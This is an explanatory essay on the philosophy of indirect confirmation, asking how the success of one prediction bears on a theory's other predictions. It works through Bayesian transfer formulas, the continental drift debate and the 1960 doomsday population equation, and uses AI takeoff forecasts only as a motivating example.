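# When one prediction of a theory comes true, what does that say about its other predictions?

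## The question and the arithmetic of shared support

Theories, economic models and forecasting scenarios usually make several predictions, which can rarely all be checked at the same time. A model that forecasts the next forty years also forecasts next year. If next year's figures match, people tend to put more trust in the forecast for the fortieth year as well. How much should the early results count? *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, has made this question topical. Readers can already check its early predictions, which start with unreliable AI assistants, but its most important part is the takeoff near the end, when AI progress goes from roughly human-level AI research to far beyond human ability.

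Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning indirect confirmation and have long disagreed about it. In *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, McLoone (2023) considers a theory that entails two hypotheses, neither of which entails the other, and asks whether evidence for one supports the other. McLoone argues that this inference is unsound as a general rule and that most existing defences of it are mistaken. It can still work when certain relations of probabilistic dependence and independence hold among the theory and its two hypotheses. The main historical example is Johannes Kepler, who used data on the elliptical orbit of Mars to justify a claim about the orbit of the Earth.

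The question is which relations allow one prediction's success to support another. The full arithmetic is short and uses four terms. The *parent theory*, T, is the theory, model or scenario that the predictions come from. A *tested prediction*, A, is one whose outcome is known. An *open prediction*, B, is one whose outcome is not yet known. *Transfer* is the change in B's probability that comes from learning A's outcome.

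### Support and likelihood ratios

Evidence *supports* a claim when it raises the claim's probability, even if the claim remains improbable. In ordinary speech, the word can also mean that the evidence leaves the claim probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* separates the two senses with a medical test. A positive result for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient has it, but the patient still probably doesn't. Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease, and the test comes out positive for 99% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A positive result then strongly supports the claim that the patient is sick, raising its probability roughly twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%. In the same way, the early success of a scenario can support its late predictions even if they remain improbable.

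If A's success supports a theory in this sense, A's failure must count against it. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an example from Robyn Dawes, who objected to a forensic psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt but would have treated the child's silence as evidence of guilt too.

How far a probability rises depends on what else could have produced the observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation has no bearing on the choice between them. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a blog post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, gives the example of trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam, which run every fifteen minutes on Mondays. Finding that they are running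 every fifteen minutes today doesn't make today more likely to be a Monday if the timetable is the same all week. Wagenmakers and Gronau use the example to amend the mathematician George Polya's rule that a conjecture becomes more credible whenever one of its consequences turns out to be true. The rule needs the proviso that the consequence was less likely if the conjecture was false than if it was true.

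### Screening off

T *screens off* A from B when anyone who already knows whether T is true would learn nothing more about B from A. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but only because both go with low air pressure, and someone who knows the air pressure can ignore the barometer. LessWrong's *screening off*, a short definition on that forum, draws the relation as a chain in which one thing leads to a second and the second to a third. With a parent theory the picture is a fork, with T at the base and a prediction at the end of each prong, but the independence is of the same kind. (McLoone traces the cases where indirect confirmation works to Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which is about forks like this one.)

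Without screening off, one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Roche and Shogenji give an example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Being an academic philosopher makes it more likely that someone has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more likely that someone is well paid, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher makes good pay more likely. The doctorate doesn't screen off the job from the salary, because among people with doctorates, whether someone is a philosopher still affects how likely they are to be well paid.

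Where screening off holds, A bears on B only through T. So if A makes T more probable and T makes B more probable, A makes B more probable. In *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, Dietrich and Moretti (2005) show, as a related result, that evidence for one hypothesis also supports any other hypothesis that is coherent enough with it, on some suitable probabilistic measure of coherence. Both results establish that some support transfers, but they don't by themselves determine how much, which is what matters most for a takeoff forecast.

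### The transfer formula

Write P(B|T) for the probability of B if T is true. Before any result is in, T is either true or false, so the probability of B is an average over the two cases:

P(B) = P(T) × P(B|T) + P(not-T) × P(B|not-T)

Now A comes true. Because T screens off A from B, the two conditional probabilities of B stay where they were, and only the weights move:

P(B|A) = P(T|A) × P(B|T) + P(not-T|A) × P(B|not-T)

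Subtract the upper line from the lower. Whatever weight T gains, not-T loses, so the transfer is

P(B|A) − P(B) = [P(T|A) − P(T)] × [P(B|T) − P(B|not-T)]

In words, the rise in B equals the rise in T multiplied by the difference that T makes to B.

The rise in T comes from Bayes's theorem, P(T|A) = P(T) × P(A|T) / P(A). Subtracting P(T) from both sides leaves P(T) × [P(A|T) − P(A)] / P(A). P(A) is itself an average over T and not-T, and putting that average inside the square bracket turns the expression into

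P(T|A) − P(T) = P(T)(1 − P(T)) × [P(A|T) − P(A|not-T)] / P(A)

The transfer disappears if any one of three things is zero.

One factor is how much T changes the probability of B, P(B|T) − P(B|not-T). If B is just as likely when T is false, learning whether T is true tells us nothing about B. For example, a takeoff scenario may include the claim that data centres will use more electricity in ten years, which is almost as likely if the scenario is false.

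Another factor is the difference that T makes to A, P(A|T) − P(A|not-T). If A was just as likely under the rival theories, as with the Monday trains, its coming true doesn't change the probability of T. A list of a scenario's successful predictions covers only the first term. Someone still has to estimate the second, which is how likely those successes were if the scenario is wrong.

The last is P(T)(1 − P(T)), which is zero for anyone certain that T is true or certain that it is false, and largest when P(T) = 1/2.

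Dividing by P(A) strongly affects the size of the change but can't make it zero. The less people expected A, the smaller the divisor and the bigger the change.

The difference that T makes to the probability of B is at most 1, so the probability of B never rises by more than that of T, and it rises by less unless T settles B completely. Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove this for a wide family of measures of support. Under screening off, evidence supports the second hypothesis in a chain less than the first, and support keeps shrinking as the chain gets longer. This result is relevant to scenarios whose final events depend on the middle ones.

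### A worked example

Let T be a theory that AI progress speeds itself up. T predicts what AI systems will do next year (A) and that takeoff will follow some years later (B). In this invented example, T has an initial probability of 0.3. If T is true, A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.8. If T is false, B still has a probability of 0.1. B's initial probability is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

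The result now depends on how likely A was if T is false. Suppose most people expected something like A anyway, and that probability was 0.6. Then P(A) is 0.69, and A's success raises the probability of T from 0.30 to 0.39. B is 0.7 more probable if T is true than if T is false, so its probability rises from 0.31 to 0.37. Suppose instead that A was a surprise, with a probability of only 0.1 if T is false. A's success then raises the probability of T to 0.79 and that of B to 0.66.

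| Chance of A if T is false | Likelihood ratio of A's success | T after success | B after success | T after failure | B after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The scenario is the same in both rows, and so is the hit. The only thing that differs is what its rivals expected.

The columns for failure show that when A was likely anyway, its failure lowers the probability of B by 0.14, while its success raises it by only 0.06. An essay in the online collection Read the Sequences gives the general reason: the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after success and after failure, so it must lie between them. Here success has a probability of 69% and failure 31%, so failure, the less likely outcome, must change the probability of B more. A safe prediction therefore supports a theory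 only slightly if it comes true but can count heavily against it if it fails. When A was a surprise, success raises the probability of B by 0.35 and failure lowers it by 0.18.

But if the theory never made A likely, A's failure lowers the theory's probability only slightly. If A had a probability of 0.2 under T and 0.05 otherwise, its absence would lower T's probability from 0.30 to about 0.27.

The surprising version of A also shows that A's success can support B through T without making B highly probable. Suppose a claim is believable when its probability is above 0.7. A's success makes T believable, at 0.79, and T, if true, makes B believable, at 0.8. Yet after A's success, B's probability is only 0.66. Roche and Shogenji prove the general point that, under screening off, if A raises the probability of T and T raises the probability of B, then A raises the probability of B, but B may not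 pass the threshold even when both of the other steps do.

Two people can also see the same surprising success and rightly change their probabilities by different amounts. If someone gave T a probability of 0.01, A's success raises it to 0.08 and raises the probability of B from 0.11 to 0.16. For someone who started at 0.9, the probability of B rises from 0.73 to 0.79. A's success can therefore give the theory real support and still leave the sceptic thinking that takeoff probably won't happen.

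If several early predictions come true, their likelihood ratios multiply, provided the predictions are independent of one another both when T is true and when it is false. Three unsurprising successes with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise the probability of B from 0.31 to 0.51. But independence is a strong assumption. If three predictions would all come true as long as spending on computing kept rising, their success provides evidence closer to that from one success than from three.

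### What exactly came true

The formula assumes that A is everything learned from the test. Okasha and Thébault, in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?*, point out that this is often false in science, because an observation usually contains more than the theory predicted. In their example, five guests attend a dinner party, and the theory is that everyone will go home in someone else's hat. An observer at the door learns that the first four guests to leave all have the wrong hat, which supports the theory. But if the observer also learns that the first two swapped hats with each other, and the next two did the same, the theory is refuted even though its first four predictions came true, because the only hat left for the fifth guest is their own.

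Forecasts have the same problem. A scenario may predict that AI companies' revenue will grow quickly. When it does, observers also see which products sold and who bought them. Those details belong in A, and they may fit a rival theory better. If a theory instead predicts an exact value and the measurement only narrows it down to a range that includes that value, the theory still gains support, though less than it would from an exact match.

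Philosophers also disagree about whether A can support a theory that A helped to shape. On one view in the encyclopedia entry, it can't, because the theory was bound to get A right. The transfer formula makes this dispute matter less, at least for curves through past data. A rival curve drawn through the same points would also match A, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whichever side is right.

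### Two assumptions

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that fit real theories imperfectly: that "not-T" behaves like a single rival, and that T is true or false as a whole.

"T is false" usually covers several alternative hypotheses, and the formula uses only their average probabilities for A and B. In the earlier version where A was likely anyway, suppose not-T consists of two rivals. On the first, which has 60% of not-T's probability, progress keeps to schedule for a few years and then stalls, so A is certain and B is impossible. On the second, which has the remaining 40%, A never happens, but a different route leads to takeoff with a probability of 0.25. The averages are still 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, so the formula still gives B a probability of 0.37 after A comes true. The correct figure is 0.313, up from 0.310, because A coming true rules out the only rival on which B could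 happen, and this cancels nearly all the increase in B's probability that comes from T becoming more likely. If the averages were the same but B could happen without T only when A did, B's probability would rise to 0.41.

Roche and Shogenji discuss an extreme case, in which the theory guarantees B but A still lowers B's probability. A zoo visitor sees an animal that looks like a zebra. This supports the theory that it is a zebra, which guarantees that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule. But a disguised mule would look the same, so the sight also makes it more probable that the animal is a disguised mule. The corresponding problem for a takeoff theory is a rival that makes all the same early predictions but predicts no takeoff.

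The other assumption fails when T is a bundle of claims that could each be true without the others. Let one claim be that computing power keeps growing through the decade, with a probability of 0.6, and let the other be that AI speeds up AI research enough to cause takeoff, with a probability of 0.5. If the claims are independent, the bundle starts at 0.3, as T did before. Let A depend only on the claim about computing power (0.9 if it is true, 0.1 if not) and B only on the claim about research (0.8 and 0.1). A's success takes the bundle from 0.30 to 0.47, which is real support for the theory as a whole. The formula would have B climb from 0.45 to 0.53. B stays at 0.45, because nothing in A touches the claim that B depends on. (Strictly speaking, this is another failure of screening off. If the bundle is false and A came true, the claim about research is the likelier culprit.)

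Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the problem of irrelevant conjunction. When someone adds an unrelated claim to a well-supported theory, the evidence for the theory seems to support the combination too. On most probabilistic accounts it does, but less than it supports the original theory, and it doesn't support the added claim at all. A scenario makes such an addition hard to notice because it presents the claims as episodes in one story.

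Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that a result isn't empirically confirmed just because it survives changes in a model's assumptions. Confirmation also requires the right relations of indirect confirmation. For example, ten growth models may all predict takeoff. If they all contain the same untested claim about research, and the data so far bear only on computing power, the data don't yet support takeoff in any of them.

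## Continental drift: when support passes from one prediction to another

Philosophers often use an example from geology to discuss how support passes from one prediction to another. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He and the geologist Alexander Du Toit pointed out that the continental shelves of South America and Africa fit together closely, and that fossils and rock formations match on both sides of the Atlantic. Still, according to *A harbinger of plate tectonics*, a commentary on a 1965 paper about that fit, geologists kept arguing about drift until the 1960s.

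Work in the 1950s on the magnetism of old rocks led a number of geologists to take drift more seriously. Iron minerals in cooling lava line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction once the rock has set. A magnetic needle that can tilt freely lies flat near the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole, so the dip of a rock's magnetism shows how far from the equator the rock formed. CCCOnline's *4.2 Paleomagnetic Evidence for Plate Tectonics* explains that the magnetism of European rocks dips more steeply the younger the rocks are, because Europe gradually moved north.

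### Laudan and Leplin's example

Laudan and Leplin (1991) point out in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* that drift theory implies both that the climates of the world's regions have changed over time and that the magnetism of old rocks in a region is out of line with today's magnetic pole. The climate claim implies nothing about magnetism, since climates could have changed even if the continents had never moved. Yet Laudan and Leplin hold that the magnetic measurements support the climate claim too, because they support drift theory, which implies that climates changed. Drift is the parent theory T, the claim about magnetism is the tested prediction A, and the claim about climate is the open prediction B.

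Laudan and Leplin use this example to argue that evidence can favour one of two empirically equivalent theories, which are theories with the same observable consequences. Many philosophers have inferred that it can't, on the assumption that all the evidence for a theory comes from the theory's own consequences. Laudan and Leplin reject that assumption. If one of the two theories follows from a broader theory with other successes, it can gain support that the other doesn't get.

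They also argue that a true consequence of a claim may provide no evidence for it. In their example, a preacher claims that reading scripture brings on puberty and cites a study in Lynchburg, Virginia, in which boys read scripture for years and all reached puberty. The claim predicts this result, but boys who don't read scripture also reach puberty, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### Okasha's objection

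Okasha (1997), in *Laudan and Leplin on Empirical Equivalence*, objected to the reasoning behind the drift example. It seems to depend on two general rules, both of which Carl Hempel had discussed in 1945 when he set out conditions for any definition of confirmation:

- The *converse consequence condition* takes support upwards. If evidence supports a claim, it also supports any theory that implies the claim.
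- The *special consequence condition* takes support downwards. If evidence supports a theory, it also supports everything that the theory implies.

If both rules hold, any evidence supports any claim. For example, rain in Lisbon yesterday would support the claim that Mars has a liquid core.

1. The rain supports the statement that it rained.
2. The conjunction "it rained in Lisbon yesterday and Mars has a liquid core" implies that it rained. By the converse consequence condition, the rain supports the conjunction.
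3. The conjunction implies that Mars has a liquid core. By the special consequence condition, the rain supports that claim.

The same steps work for any two claims, so the two rules together would let any claim support any other. Hempel saw this problem, so he kept the special consequence condition and dropped the other rule.

On a probabilistic account, we also have to reject the special consequence condition. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon credits Rudolf Carnap with showing that the condition holds if "support" means making a claim highly probable, but fails if it means raising a claim's probability. It holds in the first sense because a consequence is always at least as probable as the theory that implies it.

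Yablo and Fitelson give a simple case in *When Confirmation Transmits*. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, and the card is black. This doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. If the card is the ace of spades, it is an ace, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. In a much more extreme case of theirs, the evidence raises a theory's probability from 1% to 50% and lowers the probability of one of its logical consequences from 99% to 50%.

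The upward rule also fails in general. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives another card example. Learning that a card is a heart supports the claim that it is red, and "the card is a diamond" implies that it is red, but learning that the card is a heart rules out its being a diamond. A narrower version of the rule does hold. If a theory implies A, and neither was certain or impossible beforehand, A's coming true always raises the theory's probability.

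In the Lisbon argument, the upward step from the rain to the conjunction is sound, but the downward step from the conjunction to the liquid core is a mistake. If the rain and the liquid core are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, learning that it rained raises the probability of the conjunction from 0.25 to 0.5 but leaves that of the liquid core at 0.5.

Okasha's objection therefore refutes the general rule that support passes from one consequence of a theory to every other, but the magnetic evidence may still support the climate claim. Whether it does depends on facts about magnetism and climate that the logical relations don't include.

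### Conditions under which support passes

The question has an exact answer in terms of probability. The change in B's probability after A always equals the sum of three terms:

P(B|A) − P(B) =

[P(T|A) − P(T)] × [P(B|T) − P(B|not-T)]

\+ P(T|A) × [P(B|A and T) − P(B|T)]

\+ P(not-T|A) × [P(B|A and not-T) − P(B|not-T)]

The top line is the two-theory transfer formula, which covers the support that passes through T. The lines below it cover how A bears on B directly, first if you know T is true and then if you know T is false. Philosophers have proved several theorems about when support passes, and each limits these direct terms.

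Under screening off, both direct terms are zero, which is the case Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003. He thought testimony usually works this way. Once we know whether the reported event happened, we normally learn nothing more from the report about the event's further consequences.

He also noted an exception. Suppose that living in India makes it more likely that the Dalai Lama speaks Hindi. If he says in Hindi that he lives in India, his statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi, even for someone who already knows where he lives. Roche showed that support still passes in such cases, because the direct terms only need to be zero or positive. In another of his examples, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Even if she is wrong about the make, her report makes it more likely that the car is a sports car, since people seldom mistake a van for a Ferrari.

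Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have weakened the condition further by allowing the direct terms to be negative, as long as they cancel only part of the support that goes through T. They illustrate this with records of 700 kidney stone operations. Half the patients had open surgery, and half had their stones removed through a tube in the skin. The tube operation succeeded more often overall (83% against 78%), although it did worse than open surgery for both small stones (87% against 93%) and large ones (69% against 73%). Surgeons had mostly used the tube operation on small stones, which are easier to remove.

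Let A be the claim that a patient had the tube operation, T that the stone was small, and B that the operation succeeded. The support that goes through T is 0.0435. The direct terms are −0.0125 and −0.0060, so A raises the probability of B by 0.025. A therefore supports B, even though anyone who knew the size of the stone would count A against B.

None of these theorems guarantees that support stays strong. Roche's *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off* shows that, even with perfect screening off, A can support T substantially and T can support B substantially while A supports B only slightly. This holds on every measure of support that meets two mild requirements.

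### How support shrinks along a chain

A long scenario usually has several steps between its early and late predictions. Suppose that each event in a chain has a probability of 0.8 if the previous event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that nothing earlier matters once we know whether the previous event happened. If evidence raises the first event's probability by 0.30, it raises the second's by 0.18, the third's by 0.11 and the fourth's by 0.06. Each link multiplies the rise by 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

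Shogenji and Roche's theorem on shrinking support applies to such chains as long as no claim logically implies the one before or after it. The result holds for all thirteen measures of support they checked.

Without screening off, support can grow as it passes from one claim to another. In one of their examples, someone learns that a card is either a face card or the ace of hearts. This raises the probability that the card is a heart only from 1/4 to 4/13. If the card is a heart, it is more likely to be any king, any queen or the ace of hearts. But the evidence also supports this second claim directly, and raises its probability from 9/52 to 9/13.

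An early success supports a distant prediction more strongly if it is also direct evidence for that prediction. If a scenario has ten successive steps and there is no such direct evidence, confirming the first step adds very little support for the last.

### Dragging

Matthew Kotzen's *Dragging and Confirming* (2012) offers a condition that doesn't involve screening off and applies when T logically implies B. As Yablo and Fitelson state it, A supports B if T's probability after A is higher than B's probability was before A. This holds because B can't be less probable than a theory that implies it. If B starts at 0.4 and A raises T to 0.5, B must end at 0.5 or above, whatever the rival theories predict.

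The condition is hard to meet for a cautious theory with a safe prediction. If B already has a probability of 0.9, A must raise T's probability above 0.9 before that alone guarantees that B becomes more probable. B may become more probable anyway, but showing this requires another argument.

Yablo and Fitelson also derive an exact rule for theories that imply B. In effect, the probability of B rises by as much as that of T, plus or minus any change in the probability that B is true without T. Learning that the card is black raises the probability of the ace of spades by 1/52. It also lowers the combined probability of the other three aces by 1/52, because it rules out two of them and doubles the probability of the third. The probability that the card is an ace therefore stays the same.

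Roche and Shogenji show that dragging fails when T makes B likely without implying it, as most forecasting theories do. A weaker guarantee still holds. If T gives B a probability of 0.9, and A doesn't lower that figure, then once A comes true, B's probability is at least 0.9 times T's. Calculating this minimum doesn't require listing the rival theories, but the minimum is too low to matter unless T becomes quite probable.

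### An example with three theories

In the earlier example with two rivals to T, the rivals almost cancelled the rise in B. Rivals can also reverse it. Suppose that there are three theories about the continents, with invented probabilities:

- T is drift: the continents moved and their climates changed.
- R is a theory on which the magnetic pole wandered while the continents and their climates stayed as they were.
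- S covers everything else. On S, old rocks seldom point away from today's pole, and climates may have changed for other reasons.

| Theory | Probability before A | Chance of A | Chance of B | Probability after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.49 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Before anyone measures the rocks, the probability of B is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.43, and the probability of A is 0.55. Suppose that A comes true, and that learning this would not change the probability of B if we already knew which of the three theories was correct. The probability of T then rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Although T makes B very likely, the probability of B falls from 0.43 to 0.39.

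This happens because B could come true through either T or S. T's contribution to B's probability rises from 0.18 to 0.29, while S's falls from 0.25 to 0.09. R predicted A just as well as T did, so most of the probability S loses goes to R, which rules out B. The two-theory formula would have given B a probability of 0.50.

If A had failed instead, B's probability would have risen to 0.48, so a supporter of T would have had to treat T's failed prediction as weak evidence for B.

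How much this matters depends on how probable R was. The next table keeps T at 0.20 and moves probability between R and S.

| R before A | S before A | T after A | B before A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

At 0.16, R exactly cancels the support that B gets from T. A forecaster who has never thought of R will in effect use the top row.

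Rivals like R are always available in principle. Earman and Salmon illustrate this with Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Two measurements fit the law's curve, but they also fit a straight line. A third measurement rules out the line, but infinitely many other curves pass through all three points and disagree about the fourth. So a theory that shares T's early predictions and denies the later ones is an objection to T only if that theory is reasonably probable, and judging this takes knowledge of the subject.

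### Bundled theories

The conjunction about Lisbon and Mars is an extreme case of a *bundled theory*, one whose parts could each be true without the others. Adding an unrelated claim to a theory can also disguise failure. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, extend the problem to hypotheses that the evidence counts against. Suppose that a failed prediction lowers a theory's probability from 0.30 to 0.10. A bundle of that theory and an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.5 falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The bundle loses 0.10 and the theory alone loses 0.20, but each loses two thirds of its initial probability. Someone who compares only the absolute drops could conclude that the bundle survived the failure better.

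One response is to ask which parts of a theory the evidence supports, rather than whether it supports the whole theory. This requires a definition of "part", because in ordinary logic every theory has far too many consequences to count each one as a part. For example, "Mars has a liquid core" implies "Mars has a liquid core or it didn't rain in Lisbon yesterday". Learning that it did rain makes the second statement less probable, since it rules out one way for the statement to be true. A similar consequence can be constructed for any theory that the evidence leaves uncertain, so if supporting a theory required supporting all its consequences, evidence could never support a theory without making it certain.

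In the 1990s Ken Gemes proposed *content parts* to exclude such consequences. Roughly, a consequence is a content part if the theory implies nothing stronger that uses only the same vocabulary. "Mars has a liquid core" is a content part of the Lisbon bundle, but the either-or statement isn't, because the bundle also implies that Mars has a liquid core, which is stronger and needs no new vocabulary.

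In 2014, Gerhard Schurz used content parts to define *genuine confirmation*. Evidence genuinely confirms a theory when it raises the probability of content parts that go beyond the evidence. Rain in Lisbon does not genuinely confirm the bundle. It makes the bundle more probable only because the rain is one of the bundle's parts, and it does not raise the probability of the part that goes beyond the rain.

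Schurz also allows for partial confirmation, which most bundled forecasts would get. In the earlier bundle about computing power and AI research, two years of growth in computing power would support the forecast for the third year, which goes beyond the evidence, but would not support the claim about research.

These definitions prevent a bundle's author from claiming credit for parts that the evidence doesn't support, but they don't explain why evidence for one part should ever support another. The theory has to connect its parts in some way for that to happen.

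### Unifying theories

Wayne Myrvold proposed an account of such connections in 2003, in which a theory unifies two facts if it makes them more informative about each other. The standard illustration is Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the Sun. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, and it does so when it is on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to build this match into their models as a separate assumption. If the Earth goes round the Sun, Mars seems to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it, which is also when the Earth is between Mars and the Sun, so anyone who accepts the theory can work out one fact from the other.

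Myrvold measures how informative A and B are about each other by

I(A, B) = log [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

The value of I is zero when A and B are independent. A theory's degree of unification is the value of I assuming the theory is true, minus its value without that assumption. If support is also measured with a logarithm, so that A's support for T is log [P(T|A)/P(T)], then the support A and B together give T is the sum of their separate support and the degree of unification. A unifying theory therefore gains more support from two successes together than the sum of what each gives alone.

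Unification also affects transfer through the direct terms. Suppose that a geologist is already certain of drift and thinks a particular region is equally likely to have moved far or only a little to the north. A large misalignment in the rocks has a probability of 0.9 if the region moved far and 0.1 if it didn't, and the same figures hold for a large change in climate. If the geologist finds the misalignment, the probability of a large change in climate rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The probability of drift stays the same, but the misalignment is evidence that the region moved far.

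If someone is already certain of T, a successful prediction can't support another through T, because their confidence in T can't rise. Support inside T can still be large, but only if T contains an unknown quantity that affects both predictions, so that testing one helps determine what T predicts for the other.

Marc Lange replied to Myrvold in 2004 that unification in this sense is both too easy and too difficult to achieve. It could be too easy because the bare hypothesis that A and B are either both true or both false makes each completely informative about the other, though it explains neither. It could be too difficult when people already know that two facts go together. Sailors knew that the tides follow the Moon long before Newton explained why, so his theory could add little to what they could infer about the tides from the Moon. Most people would still say that his theory unified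 the two.

Lange's reply damages an account of what unification is. It does less damage to using Myrvold's measure for the transfer of support, because the geologist's reasoning is correct whether or not drift unifies anything. But the bare hypothesis shows how easily an author can write a link between two predictions into a theory. B gains support from the link only to the extent that there is reason to think the link is real, and A's success alone can't provide much of that reason if A was likely without the link.

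### Which conditions drift meets

In the drift example, T doesn't screen off the magnetic evidence from the climate claim, so Shogenji's condition fails. It fails because dip depends on latitude. If the Earth's magnetic field, averaged over thousands of years, lines up with the axis on which the Earth turns, then

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

So a rock with a dip of 36° formed about 20° from the equator. If it now lies at a latitude of 50°, the region has moved from the tropics to somewhere much cooler. Even a geologist who already accepts drift learns about past climates from the dip, because a continent that had moved only east or west might have kept much the same climate. The direct term is therefore positive in the case where drift is true.

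The direct term for the case where drift is false depends on the alternatives. One is that the Earth's whole outer layer shifted relative to the axis, carrying the continents without moving them apart. This would also change latitudes and climates, so the magnetic evidence would still support the climate claim. The alternative that lowers the term is R, in which the magnetic pole wandered by itself. Geologists have good reason to give R a low probability. Over long periods, the magnetic field averages out close to the axis. Also, if the continents have stayed put, rocks of the same age on different continents indicate different positions for the pole, which a single wandering pole can't explain.

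If R is ruled out, the example meets Roche's weaker condition, and the magnetic evidence supports the claim about climate. If R kept a modest probability, the example could still meet Peijnenburg and Atkinson's condition. Dragging probably doesn't apply, because the climate claim was more probable than the theory from the start. Fossil plants and traces of ancient glaciers had already made past changes of climate very likely when many geologists still doubted drift. The theorem on shrinking support doesn't apply either, because it assumes screening off.

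Laudan and Leplin were therefore right about their example, and Okasha was right that no general rule lies behind it. But their description, in which support passes up to drift theory and then down to another prediction, leaves out the direct inference from magnetism to latitude, which is the most useful part. Researchers who study ancient climates now make this inference. *A Paleolatitude Calculator for Paleoclimate Studies* introduced a website that uses magnetic data to work out a site's past latitude, where possible for the last 200 million years. These estimates have their own errors. When *Paleolatitude.org 3.0* compared reconstructions for dinosaur fossils, most of the differences in latitude came from the choice of reference frame, which fixes the positions of the plates relative to the Earth as a whole. Researchers can estimate such errors and reduce them with more measurements,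 without first deciding how probable drift theory is.

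## The 1960 doomsday equation: a growth law that fitted and then failed

Geologists could work out ancient latitudes directly from the magnetism of rocks, but a forecast that extends a curve usually can't be checked so directly. Its early values tell us about its later ones only if the same law still holds. The best-known example is an equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published in *Science* in November 1960. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years, and the curve that fitted them best reaches infinity in 2026.

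### The equation

With N as the number of people and t as the date in years, the equation is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of day was a joke, since the 1960 paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way.

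Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and each member of it has better prospects. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. The data suggested that the rate is almost proportional to the population, and if it is exactly proportional, then

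dN/dt = a × N²

Here a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half the time left before that date: about 33 years from 1960, then 17, then 8. A population that grows by a fixed percentage instead doubles at equal intervals and never becomes infinite. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives the fitted constant as 5.5 × 10^−12, so each extra billion people adds a little over half a percentage point to annual growth.

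Nobody thought the population could really become infinite. Demographers pointed out at the time that it can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a joke about assuming that a trend never changes and partly as a call to control population growth. His intentions don't change what the law predicts, which is a world population of over 20 billion by 2020. That can serve as the open prediction B, with the law as the parent theory T.

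### Serrin's check in 1975

The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But in July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin published *Is Doomsday on Target?* in *Science* and found the population at or ahead of the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists Serrin's article and his own 1987 article, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

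Here are the equation's values, in billions, beside recent United Nations estimates:

| Year | Equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The equation's prediction was about 12% too low in 1975 and about 12% too high in 2000. Its typical error on the data up to 1958 was only 7%, so even the 1975 prediction wasn't a close match. People counted the 1975 prediction as a success because the actual population was higher than predicted, which was the more alarming direction.

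How much Serrin's result should have raised the probability of B depends on what the rival theories predicted for 1975. A population of 3 billion in 1960 that grew by a steady 2% a year would have reached 4.0 billion in 1975, which is closer to the truth than the equation's figure. Other rivals predicted that growth would slow down. The ecologist Edward Deevey forecast in 1960 that the population would follow an S-shaped curve and level off, according to the think tank NCPA. Frejka (1973), in *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population*, projected that it would level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. All these theories still predicted roughly 4 billion people in 1975, because any slowdown would have had little effect by then.

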